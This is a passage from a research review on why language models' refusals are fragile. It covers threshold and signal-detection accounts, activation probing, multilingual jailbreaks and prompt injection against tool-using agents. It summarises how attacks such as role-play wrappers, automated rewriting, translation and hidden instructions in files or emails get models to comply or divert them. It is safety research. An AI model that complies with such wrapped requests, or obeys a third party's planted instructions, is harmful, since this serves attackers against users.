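4. These movements change the decision only when the signal is close to the cut-off, so that is where the model wavers.
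5. An attack pushes the signal down or the cut-off up, and the requests that were already close to the cut-off are the first to cross it.

Suppose the small movements follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If a request's average signal is D above the cut-off, its compliance rate is Φ(−D), where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. An attack that lowers the signal by a raises the rate to Φ(a − D). For an attack with a = 2:

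| Distance above the cut-off, D | Compliance rate, plain request | Chance of any compliance in 25 plain tries | Compliance rate under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 99% | 84% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 44% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 3% | 16% |
| 4 | 0.003% | under 0.1% | 2.3% |

The attack leaves the requests in the same order, so inconsistent answers to a plain request are a reliable sign of vulnerability, but consistent refusal is much weaker evidence of safety. A tester who sends 25 variants of a request at D = 2 will probably see only refusals, yet the attack succeeds on that request half the time. The same test can hardly distinguish D = 3 from D = 4, although the attack succeeds seven times as often at D = 3.

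The prediction also depends on the attack moving every request by about the same amount. If the shifts are independent of the distances and have the same standard deviation, a request's distances before and after the attack have a correlation of 1/√2, or 0.71. If the shifts have twice the standard deviation, the correlation falls to 1/√5, or 0.45. Much of the evidence for and against the account therefore concerns whether attacks act on one common signal.

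### A shifted cut-off or poor discrimination

A model can comply with harmful requests because its cut-off is too high or because its signal doesn't separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, measures the two separately. If H is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones, then

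d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

d′ is the distance between the average signals of harmful and harmless requests, in standard deviations, and c is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. With a lower c, the model refuses more of both kinds of request.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied these measures to 13 models. They kept the requests fixed and varied the system prompt, using 72 prompts with eight priorities, such as refusing unsafe requests or answering directly. The priority explained 29% of the variance in c that other factors left unexplained, but only 8% of the corresponding variance in d′. Every model had a lower cut-off when the prompt prioritised refusing than when it prioritised answering, and the average c was 0.30 and 0.55 respectively. At a typical d′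 of 2.4, this difference would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 82%, and refusals of harmless ones from about 4% to 7%. More explicit instructions also lowered the cut-off but did not reliably improve d′.

Models differed much more in d′, which ranged from 0.98 for a distilled DeepSeek model to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The figures for Gemini, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 come from only 28 to 30 requests each, compared with 850 for the open models, so their exact order is unreliable.

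Under the threshold account, discrimination has a large effect on how consistently a model responds to paraphrases. If the cut-off is midway between the two averages, 34% of harmful requests lie within half a standard deviation of it when d′ is 1, but only 6% when d′ is 4. When d′ is 1, lowering the cut-off by one standard deviation would reduce the 34% to 14%, but the model would then refuse 69% of harmless requests. A developer could therefore make a model appear more consistent on harmful requests by making it refuse more. Measuring consistency on harmless requests too would reveal this.

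Gupta and Tanwisuth ran no jailbreaks and inferred d′ and c from refusals alone, so their results don't prove that a harm signal exists inside the model. They also counted requests for clarification as non-refusals, which may make some models look worse at discriminating than they are. Their results do offer a simple explanation of how system prompts can change attack success: a prompt may move the cut-off without changing how well the model recognises harm.

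### Looking for the signal inside the model

Researchers can look for the signal in a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues averaged the activations for harmful prompts and for harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of possible activations, called the refusal direction. According to the summary in *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), adding this direction to the activations made models refuse harmless prompts, and removing it made them stop refusing harmful ones. The pattern held in 13 open chat models. This is strong evidence that something like step 2 of the threshold account happens, because changing one quantity changed the decision.

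Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested whether a similar direction could account for changes in attack success. They gave seven open models system prompts describing five personalities, including agreeable and conscientious, and reused jailbreaks prepared without those prompts. One attack on Llama-2-7B succeeded 2% of the time with no personality and 58% with the conscientious one. Without a jailbreak, every model refused all the harmful requests under every personality. This fits the threshold account if plain requests lie far above the cut-off and the jailbreak brings them close enough for the personality to matter. The result is discouraging for consistency tests, because a tester who sent only plain requests under different personalities would have found perfect consistency and missed the 56-point difference.

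To find the direction, Park and colleagues recorded the activations of Llama-2-13B just before it responded to each of 50 jailbreak prompts. They did this under six conditions, five with a personality and one without. They then fitted a logistic regression to separate successful attacks from failed ones, and measured the average position of each condition's activations along the resulting direction. This position had a correlation of 0.94 with the attack success rate.

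The correlation of 0.94 is weak evidence because it rests on only six conditions, all with one model and one attack. The 95% interval is 0.54 to 0.99, the same as for Beyer and colleagues' six model families. The p-values reported for similar correlations at three depths of the model match five data points, not six, which would make the interval wider. The correlation is also partly circular, because the regression places successes high on the direction and failures low, so a condition with more successes will almost automatically have a higher average.

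A better test used the same direction on 15 role prompts shared online, such as one for a philosophy tutor. The correlation was 0.61, with an interval of roughly 0.14 to 0.86. The direction therefore seems to carry some information beyond the prompts used to find it, although the model, attack and requests were the same. Park and colleagues don't claim that movement along the direction causes the jailbreaks to succeed.

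Their results also conflict with a simple shift in the cut-off, which should have raised the success rate of every attack. The conscientious personality raised one attack's success rate against Llama-2-7B by 56 points but left another's unchanged at 16%.

Rewording a personality description affected attack success less than replacing it with a different personality. Across 50 paraphrases, the choice among five personalities explained 74% of the variance in attack success. Even so, attacks succeeded 6% of the time with the agreeable personality's original wording and an average of 18% of the time with its ten paraphrases, so testing only the original would have underestimated the risk by a factor of three.

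### Disturbing the activations

A more direct internal test is to disturb the activations and check whether the model's response changes. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space*, alter the activations at a chosen layer during generation and measure the negative log probability of the model's original response. If a small disturbance makes a refusal much less probable, the refusal is fragile. This is similar to a paraphrase test, except that it changes the activations instead of the wording, and it doesn't require a judge to label the responses.

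Some requests were vulnerable at every layer. This supports the idea that fragility belongs partly to the request, as the threshold account requires, rather than coming from a weakness in one part of the model. The most vulnerable layer changed after training meant to improve robustness, so a test that checked only the layer that had been weakest before could miss the new weak point.

An earlier version of the work, *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025), describes a collection of 4,862 successful attacks of this kind on eight models. Ordinary users can't alter a model's activations, so these attacks show where refusals are fragile, but not that a written prompt would exploit the same weakness. However, Gu and colleagues report that their method has some potential to produce jailbreaks that work through the prompt alone.

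### Do harm scores predict which jailbreaks succeed?

If the threshold account is right, a measure of the internal harm signal should help predict which attacks succeed. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, trained a classifier to score how harmful a prompt is from the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each word influences another. They then wrapped each of 100 harmful requests in one of five kinds of jailbreak and recorded whether Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response. The jailbreaks raised the share of harmful responses from 5% to 27%.

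The researchers measured how well scores predicted outcomes using the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The harm score distinguished harmful plain requests from harmless ones well, with an AUROC of 0.936. Its AUROC for predicting which wrapped requests would succeed was only 0.220, meaning that successful attacks usually had lower harm scores than failed ones.

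A filter that blocks prompts with high harm scores works poorly against successful attacks. At a setting that blocked 5.7% of harmless prompts, it stopped 42.5% of the failed attacks but only 14.8% of the successful ones (4 of 27). The harm score does predict jailbreak success, but successful attacks tend to have lower scores, and the filter needs them to have higher ones. An AUROC of 0.220 means that the successful attack had the lower score in 78% of pairs of successful and failed attacks. This supports the threshold account, which predicts that jailbreaks succeed when the harm signal is low.

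Two details strengthen this reading. Among the 95 requests that Llama had refused in plain form, the 23 that succeeded after wrapping also tended to have lower scores than the rest (AUROC 0.254). The final score was also a better predictor of these successes than the size of the drop caused by the wrapping. Under the threshold account, success depends on which side of the cut-off a request ends up on, however far it has moved.

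The evidence is thin because one automated judge counted only 27 successes, and a second confirmed just 14 of them. The result also doesn't hold for every model or attack. For Mistral, a score computed from its own activations had an AUROC of 0.470, close to chance, even though 70 of the 100 wrapped requests succeeded and gave plenty of data. The two judges agreed on only 66% of Mistral's responses, however, so labelling errors may have hidden a relation. Among stronger attacks on Llama, the AUROC was about 0.2 for two that optimise text automatically. It was 0.48 both for one that has a second language model rewrite the request and for one that fills the prompt with examples of compliance, so something other than the harm score determined which requests succeeded, at least for those two attacks.

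The activations contain more information about an attack's success than the harm score captures. Luo and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether attacks succeeded instead of whether requests were harmful, and its AUROC was 0.930 on requests outside its training data. On a separate collection of jailbreaks, its AUROC fell to 0.725, compared with 0.651 for a simple model based on word frequencies. A classifier based on activations that works well on familiar attacks can therefore lose much of its advantage on unfamiliar ones.

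### More than one signal

Other studies suggest that harm recognition and refusal are separate inside a model. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, cite a 2023 finding that in 90% of successful jailbreaks, the model's activations still represented the request as harmful. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) also cites evidence that some jailbreaks weaken refusal without reversing the model's judgement of harm. If so, a request could be far above any threshold for harm and still get a harmful answer.

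Attacks also differ in which signal they change. *HARC* (2026) compares three well-known attacks by their effects on separate directions for harm and refusal:

| Attack | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| DAN, which has the model play an unrestricted character | Intact | Suppressed |
| PAIR, which has a second language model rewrite the request | Pushed below zero | Activated |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed |

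If these patterns hold generally, a model's inconsistency under ordinary paraphrase might predict the success of attacks that change the same signal as paraphrasing does, but be of little use for predicting the success of other attacks.

The same attack may succeed for different reasons on different requests. Kumar and Ahuja took successful jailbreaks and searched for the smallest set of changes to the model's activations that would make it refuse again. On a Llama model, they needed six changes on average, each to one interpretable feature at one position in the text. They designed the method to explain one jailbreak at a time because the features that matter may depend on both the attack and the kind of harm requested.

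Cases close to the cut-off matter most for the threshold account. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) describes a test that created such cases by starting the model's response with a mildly accommodating phrase. The model then refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and complied with the other 29. A single direction separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.73, and combining about 30 directions raised it to about 0.84. With only 70 requests, 0.84 is probably too high. The single direction's score is well above chance, but it leaves much of the variation among borderline cases unexplained.

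Behaviour under random variation gives another reason to doubt that one number per request is enough. In the barrier model that Biroli fitted to five models, each request has a baseline safety and a separate susceptibility to variation. If a request's distance from one cut-off determined both, safer requests should be less susceptible in every model. The correlation between the two was negative in four of the models (−0.22 to −0.52) but +0.48 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, where requests with safer baselines tended to be more susceptible. Paraphrases, which Biroli didn't test, might give a different pattern.

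The threshold account seems to be a useful approximation for some models and attacks. It explains why models respond inconsistently to borderline requests and why some jailbreaks succeed on requests with low harm scores. But it doesn't justify ranking requests by how inconsistently a model responds to them on plain prompts and expecting every attack's success rates to follow that ranking.

### How often a model breaks, and where

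Even an accurate list of one model's weak points may not apply to another model. Chang, Kuo and colleagues tested this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, using 150 small models, each with one billion parameters. They started with 25 sets of pretraining data, the text a model first learns from. For each set, they took three models pretrained identically except for the random seed, which determines the model's starting values and the order of the data. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy.

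Every model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each. For each pair of models, the researchers calculated how closely the rates of non-refusal matched from prompt to prompt, after correcting for sampling noise:

| What the two models share | Average correlation across prompts | Chance that a prompt with at least 90% success on one also has it on the other | Chance that the other reverses a 10 to 20 point lead of one jailbreak template over another |
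|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| The same data, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither the run nor the data | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Pretraining a model again on the same data therefore changed its weak points almost as much as using different data did. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. Someone who knew everything about a model's training except the random variation in its pretraining run would usually pick a template other than the most effective one.

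By contrast, a model's average rate of non-refusal depended much more on the data, which accounted for 49% of the variance between models. The pretraining run accounted for 32% and the order of the safety training examples for 19%. These shares are imprecise (the interval for the data is 12% to 70%), but they suggest that a model's overall vulnerability reflects general features of its training, while many of its specific weak points are accidental. A consistency test might therefore estimate the overall rate even if it couldn't identify which attacks would work.

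The correlation of 0.984 suggests that weak points remain when the same safety training is repeated, so requests that drew inconsistent responses before are worth testing again. After a new pretraining run, the tester should look for weak points afresh. A consistency test can still find the weak points of the model it is run on, because accidents of that model's pretraining also affect its responses to plain requests.

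A correlation of 0.779 between models with different data is also far from zero. Some requests are easier and some templates stronger for almost every model. When Chang and colleagues removed the average effects of request and template on one set of prompts, the gap in correlation between models from the same run and models from different runs grew from 0.210 to 0.525. What a pretraining run adds is thus largely a matter of which template works on which request. The threshold account, in its simplest form, has each template shift every request by the same amount, and so leaves little room for such pairings. (Some of the effect could come from the curved relation between the signal and the compliance rate.)

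All of these models were small, and the main judge missed many refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8%, which an audit corrected to 27.8%. Human labels for four of the models still showed closer agreement within a pretraining run than between runs, so judge errors are unlikely to explain the main result.

Data from the same experiment could directly test whether attacks succeed most on requests that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. Each of the 150 models also gave 20 responses to each of 1,240 plain harmful requests, and Chang and colleagues have released their judge's labels for individual prompts. Researchers could match plain requests to their jailbroken versions and check whether a model's occasional compliance with a plain request predicts that the jailbroken version will succeed. They should first subtract each request's average difficulty for the other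 models. Otherwise, requests that easily get compliance from every model would produce a correlation that doesn't show where a particular model is weak.

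## Comparing languages: the same request in translation

Translation changes almost every word of a prompt, and often the alphabet, but keeps the request the same, so it tests consistency over a much larger change of form than paraphrasing within one language. It is also an attack, because anyone with translation software can try a harmful request in a language that safety training barely covers.

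A model's language gap is the rate at which it gives harmful answers in other languages minus the rate in English. A large gap shows that the model is less safe in those languages than in English. Showing that models with larger gaps are also more vulnerable to other attacks would require a correlation across models. Like the range of refusal rates across wordings, the gap can hide inconsistency, because requests that get harmful answers only in English can cancel out requests that get them only in another language.

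### Translation as an attack

In 2023, Deng and colleagues translated 315 harmful English prompts into several other languages to make a test called MultiJail. According to the summary in *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), they found that models gave harmful answers about three times as often in low-resource languages, which have little training text, as in high-resource ones. GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 83.49% of the prompts in Kiswahili.

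*Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) repeated the test on seven commercial models in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest rate of harmful responses, 17.4% in isiZulu, and reached 13.0% in Kiswahili. No other model exceeded 10% in any language. Every model had its lowest rate in English, but the differences between languages weren't statistically significant (p = 0.089).

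The 83% and 17% figures can't be compared directly as a measure of progress. Marx and Dunaiski kept only the 47 prompts with the best machine translations, so 17.4% is about eight prompts. Deng and colleagues tested harmful prompts both on their own and in deliberate jailbreaks, and Marx and Dunaiski don't state which condition produced the 83.49%. The seven models Marx and Dunaiski tested, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

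### Translated and localised requests

*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, October 2026) reports a much larger test, using 200 harmful requests from HarmBench in English and 59 other languages. Models often refuse to translate harmful text, so the researchers first had a language model replace the harmful words in each request with labelled blanks, such as one for an illicit substance. The model then translated the harmless template and filled the blanks in the new language.

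The method separates a change of language from a change of cultural content, which ordinary translation tests mix together. The translated version of a request has generic harmful terms in its blanks, while the localised version has at least one term specific to the culture, such as a local extremist movement or a historical atrocity. A third version has harmless terms in the blanks to measure over-refusal.

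The table gives the percentage of requests that drew harmful answers from eight open models. The last column is for localised requests placed inside jailbreak wrappers, which are ready-made texts meant to stop the model from refusing.

| Model | English | Translated | Localised | Localised, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
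| Apertus v1.5 8B | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 24.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.0 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 10.3 |
| Apertus 8B | 6.8 | 10.1 | 12.2 | 31.8 |
| Apertus 70B | 5.3 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 30.9 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.2 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 16.6 |

English results were a poor guide to safety in other languages. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between English and translated rates was only about 0.2. Olmo tied for the lowest rate in English but had the highest in translation. Llama had the highest rate in English and did better in translation.

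Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, found a similar reversal between two sizes of Llama 3.1 in 12 European languages. In English, the 8B model looked safer, giving harmful answers to 0.6% of prompts, compared with 3.3% for the 70B model. In Latvian, the rates were 34.6% for the 8B model and 5.6% for the 70B model, and across all 12 languages they averaged 10.3% and 3.0%. The researchers generated the prompts separately in each language instead of translating them, so part of the difference between languages may come from the prompts. Both models received the same prompts, however, so the reversal doesn't depend on this.

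An average over many languages can also be misleading. In the study by Neuwinger and colleagues, the share of harmful requests to which Llama 3.3 70B gave harmful answers ranged from 0.4% in Dutch to 16.0% in Yoruba, and was 14.5% in Japanese. How readily the model refuses requests in each language helps explain some of this variation. It refused 27.8% of harmless requests in Dutch and 0.7% in Japanese. If every answer that wasn't harmful counts as a refusal, d′, which measures how well a model separates harmful from harmless requests, is about 3.2 in Dutch and 3.5 in Japanese. Llama therefore seems to tell the two kinds apart about equally well in both languages but refuse much more readily in Dutch. The refusal rates for harmless requests are probably too high, because human experts agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels.

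Localising the requests made most of the models less likely to give harmful answers, though Apertus 8B became more likely to. Localising a request could also change the wording around the local term, so Neuwinger and colleagues ran a further test on Apertus 8B and Olmo that kept that wording fixed. Apertus gave harmful answers to 11.2% of requests with generic terms and 13.1% with local ones; for Olmo, the figures were 14.0% and 13.3%. Local terms hardly changed how often the models complied, but they did change which requests succeeded, since fewer than half of the requests that succeeded in at least one form succeeded in both.

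Some of that disagreement would probably also have appeared between two sets of generic terms. The share of templates that produced a harmful answer from Apertus 70B rose from 12.3% with one choice of terms per template to 29.9% with all the choices tested. A test that uses one version of each request in each language can therefore miss most of the weak points.

Judge error is a problem again when each request has hundreds of versions. Each request had about 870 translated variants, and Qwen3.5 27B gave a harmful answer to at least one variant for 42% of the requests it had refused in the original English. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in a thousand would produce a figure of 58% for a model that never complied.

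### Models that don't understand the request

A model that can't understand a harmful request is unlikely to carry it out, so it may look safe. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) sent six models 400 harmful prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that shares much of its vocabulary with English. Native speakers labelled about 120 responses per model and language, judging separately whether each was harmful and whether the model had understood the prompt.

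The results for Qwen3 32B show the problem:

| Share of prompts | English | Yoruba | Nigerian Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 34% | 1% | 27% |
| Harmful answer | 13% | 1% | 28% |
| Understood | 99% | 8% | 87% |

Qwen3 gave one harmful answer to the 120 Yoruba prompts and refused very few, but it understood only about 10 of them. These results therefore don't show that it is much safer in Yoruba than in English, or that it has almost no safeguards in Yoruba. If the harmful answer was to a prompt it understood, the rate among understood prompts was one in ten, close to the 13% in English, but a sample of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to 45%. The Pidgin results are much better evidence of a real gap, because Qwen3 understood most of those prompts and gave harmful answers twice as often as in English.

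Dividing harmful answers by understood prompts doesn't always solve the problem. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 11% of Yoruba prompts but understood only 8%, so some of those answers must have been to prompts it hadn't understood. The comprehension labels may also be unreliable for some models. Annotators labelled GPT-4o mini as understanding 50% of English prompts and 72% of Yoruba ones. It refused 47% of the English prompts, and they may have counted many of those refusals as failures to understand.

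Ifebi and colleagues made the opposite error in their tests of 18 languages by counting every answer other than a refusal as a successful attack. They reported an attack success rate of 100% for Llama 3.1 8B in Yoruba. In the study by Anyanwu and colleagues, the same model also refused none of the Yoruba prompts, yet only 11% of its answers were harmful. The prompts were different, but the two teams probably observed similar behaviour and scored it differently. Ifebi and colleagues did exclude incoherent answers, but their filter mainly checked whether an answer was in the expected language or English, so an irrelevant answer could pass.

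Irrelevant answers are easy to find. In *Lost in Translation?* (Shukla, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a model asked in Kannada for help with phishing replied with facts about the Kannada language and the region's silk. On average, half of the three models' answers in Hindi were neither refusals nor harmful, but the same was true of 56% of their answers in English. This category therefore includes much more than misunderstanding.

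Harmless requests are a better check of whether a model understands a language. If a model answers the harmless version of a request sensibly in Yoruba but fails to refuse the harmful version, the failure is unlikely to come from not knowing the language. Without this check, a model that understands few languages could appear to have a smaller language gap than a more capable model with the same safety training, because it would give few harmful answers in the languages it does not understand.

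### Why refusals weaken outside English

One likely cause is that safety training in English carries over only partly to other languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested this with a version of Llama 3.1 70B whose refusals other developers had disabled. They trained it to refuse again using only English examples. The rate of harmful answers fell from 81% to almost zero in English but only from 73% to 20% in Slovenian. Training on examples in all 12 languages brought the Slovenian rate down to 1.5%, but used 12 times as many examples. English training carried over better in the smaller 8B model, cutting the Slovenian rate from 58% to 2%.

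When a refusal doesn't carry over to another language, the model may represent harm less clearly in that language, or it may represent harm clearly but still not refuse. Ifebi and colleagues found signs of both problems in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each language, they trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's activations whether a prompt was one of 385 harmful requests or a harmless counterpart with the same structure.

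The classifier worked well in most languages, with an AUROC of at least 0.85 even in some where the models often failed to refuse, such as Swahili and Hindi. In those languages, the activations contained information about harm but didn't reach far enough along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because a classifier can detect traces of harmful words that the model doesn't use. In Yoruba and Zulu, the classifier did little better than chance in the later layers, so the models seem to have lost the information about harm by then.

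Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, intervened in the models instead. They identified neurons that contributed to refusals, along with the connections between them across layers, and replaced their activity on harmful prompts with its average on harmless ones. This raised Qwen3 8B's rate of harmful answers outside English from 33% to 83%, while the same change to randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. Changing only the connections that other languages share with English raised the rate to 92%. Refusals in other languages therefore depend heavily on the same parts of the model as refusals in English. (It isn't clear why changing fewer connections did more damage. In Llama 3.1 8B, it did less.)

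Languages that shared more of these connections with English also had lower rates of harmful answers before the intervention. This fits the idea that harmful requests in some languages don't reach the parts of the model that produce refusals. The intervention doesn't prove this, because making a harmful prompt look harmless inside the model should cause compliance in any language, whatever caused the original difference in rates.

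These explanations give some reason to doubt that a language gap would predict vulnerability in English. If the gap mainly measures how well English safety training carries over to other languages, a model could have a large gap and still be very hard to attack in English, where the training applies in full.

### The language gap and other attacks

Neuwinger and colleagues come closest to testing whether a gap on plain requests is associated with vulnerability to jailbreaks. They took 300 localised requests in each of 58 languages, put them in jailbreak wrappers from a public toolkit, and sent the same wrapped prompts to all eight models.

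Across eight models, the attack success rate on these prompts has a rank correlation of about 0.62 with the language gap, which is the translated rate minus the English rate. The 95% interval runs from −0.15 to 0.92, and even that is too narrow because three of the eight models are versions of Apertus. Attack success correlates more strongly, at 0.81, with the rate of harmful answers to the same kind of localised request without a wrapper. With that rate held fixed, the correlation between the gap and attack success falls to about 0.36, which is indistinguishable from zero with only eight models. The gap may have some predictive value, but these results don't show that it improves on predictions from the rate without a wrapper.

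Apertus v1.5 8B is an exception. Its gap was only 1.6 points, and it gave harmful answers to fewer than 2% of plain requests in other languages. With wrappers, the figure was 24.6%. Testing with plain translations alone would have made it look like one of the safest of the eight models.

A smaller experiment by Neuwinger and colleagues matched the conditions more closely. They chose 200 request templates, each in one language, half from HarmBench and half from WildGuardMix, a collection of adversarial prompts. They tried every localised request without a wrapper and then in ten different wrappers.

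| Model | Localised, no wrapper | Average wrapper | At least one of ten wrappers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 8.0% | 26.1% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 19.2% | 60.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 19.6% | 17.0% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.5% | 0.45% | 4.0% |

Olmo had by far the largest known language gap of these models, but it was not the most sensitive to jailbreak wrappers. In the HarmBench test, its rate of harmful answers was 1.3% in English and averaged 21.5% over all 60 languages, while the gaps for Apertus and Llama were about 5 and 6 points. The average wrapper didn't measurably raise Olmo's rate (the 95% interval for the change is −7.1 to +2.0 points), but it raised the rate by 18 points for Apertus and 11 for Llama.

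Different wrappers also worked on different requests. The attacker gets ten attempts in the last column and one in the first, so the two columns aren't comparable. If each wrapper independently had a 26.1% chance of working on any request to Apertus, 95% of requests would have succeeded at least once, but only 64.8% did. Success was concentrated in some of the requests, as it was in the attacks with repeated attempts.

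The ranking of languages can change under attack too. Marx and Dunaiski replayed 55 multi-turn jailbreak conversations, and on average 72.7% succeeded in English, compared with 49.1% in isiZulu and 45.7% in isiXhosa. With plain prompts, English had been the safest language for every model. The ranking reversed partly because they chose conversations that people had already used successfully in English. Poor translation probably also contributed, since the models gave more irrelevant or nonsensical answers in isiXhosa and isiZulu.

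Marx and Dunaiski go further and call translation quality the critical factor. When native speakers corrected the opening prompts and continued the conversations themselves, the success rate rose by about 12 to 13 points in isiXhosa and isiZulu. But human testers also raised the rate by 15 points in English, where there was no translation to correct. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from people adapting to the models' answers.

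Even two ways of disguising a request in the same language can give very different results. In tests by Ifebi and colleagues, Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model, failed to refuse 14% of plain Korean translations, but 98% when the Korean was written in Latin letters. Qwen2.5 7B failed to refuse 75% of plain Yoruba translations but refused every Yoruba prompt in altered spelling. The tests counted every non-refusal as a success, so the 98% may include answers to prompts the model couldn't read. The results still show that a model's refusal rate on plain translations is a poor predictor of its refusal rate on a different disguise.

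The size of a model's language gap also depends on the requests. Miao and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful answers was 47 points higher in Swahili than in English on AdvBench, and 23 points higher on MultiJail. In Korean, it was 18 points higher than in English on AdvBench and 38 points higher on MultiJail, so which of the two languages was weaker depended on the test set. Neuwinger and colleagues found an average gap of 6 points for the same model on HarmBench and none on WildGuardMix. Language gaps from different studies can't be combined in one correlation across models, because the differences between test sets could be larger than the differences between models.

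Training that closes the gap between languages can also reduce jailbreaks. After Neuwinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B on their multilingual data, its average rate over the 60 languages fell from 21.5% to 2.9%, and its attack success rate with wrappers fell from 22.3% to 1.0%. But the training data included more than 56,000 wrapped harmful requests paired with refusals. The model could have learned to resist wrappers from those examples, so the result doesn't show that greater consistency between languages made it more robust.

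None of these studies shows that a model's language gap predicts its vulnerability to attacks in English. Neuwinger and colleagues tested wrapped harmful requests only in languages other than English. Marx and Dunaiski tested seven models with both plain translated prompts and English jailbreaks, but they didn't correlate the two. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest rates on plain translations, while GPT-4o mini had the highest on English multi-turn jailbreaks, at 83.6%. With 47 plain prompts and most rates below 10%, the data were unlikely to reveal a correlation. Adding wrapped English requests to the test by Neuwinger and colleagues would provide the missing measurement. This would take a few hundred more prompts per model, but a clear answer would require many more than eight models.

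## Prompt injection and tool-using agents

In all the attacks described so far, a user wants harmful help and tries to get past a refusal. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in what the model reads. The main targets are agents, models that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. The agent fails by following the wrong person's instructions, so a measure of how consistently a model refuses may be of little use for predicting this failure.

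### Diversion without refusal

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as agents on 40 command-line tasks, such as debugging and deploying software. The researchers hid 56 kinds of malicious instruction in files and program output the agents would read. An agent counted as compromised only if the hidden text changed what it did. The injections compromised 19.6% of runs on average, ranging from 3.2% to 41.9% across models. The lowest figure, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, isn't evidence of robustness, because a spending limit cut its runs short. No model refused in more than 1.0% of runs.

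Inconsistent refusal can't explain that range. If an agent's refusal rate p is at most 1%, the variance of its refusals, p(1−p), is at most 0.01, so its flip rate will be close to zero.

One reason for the lack of refusals is that the attacker's goal can look like ordinary work. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In one scenario, the injection had to make an email assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are per attempt, so a persistent attacker would do much better.

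An injection's harmfulness still seems to have some effect on whether it succeeds. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compares injections whose goals lie close to the user's task. Injections aimed at a harmful result succeeded less often than those aimed at a merely incorrect one, for all seven models and on both sets of tasks. Safety training may therefore offer some protection, but the incorrect results could also have been easier to obtain for other reasons.

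### Two arguments about following instructions

The user's instructions and the contents of a web page usually reach a language model as one stream of text. Training a model to better recognise and follow instructions in any wording could also make it better at following an attacker's. *Silent Egress* (2026) argues that a perfect instruction-follower would carry out injected instructions exactly as written. Such a model would also complete the user's task however it was worded, so it would get the best score on a consistency test even though anyone could divert it.

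Some results on older and smaller models fit this argument. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025) describes 2022 tests in which attackers hijacked the largest GPT-3 model 24.28% of the time and the much smaller GPT-2 7.85% of the time. Weaker models often produced text related to the injected instruction without obeying it. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that the models that performed their tasks best were the easiest to hijack.

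The opposite argument starts from the premise that an agent's actions should depend only on the user's goal and the facts the agent discovers, so neither rewording the task nor planting a stranger's instruction should change them. An agent with a stable representation of its task can check each new instruction against it, but one that works out its task afresh from surface cues may start following whatever text looks most like a command. If so, inconsistency under paraphrase and diversion by injection have the same cause, and one should predict the other.

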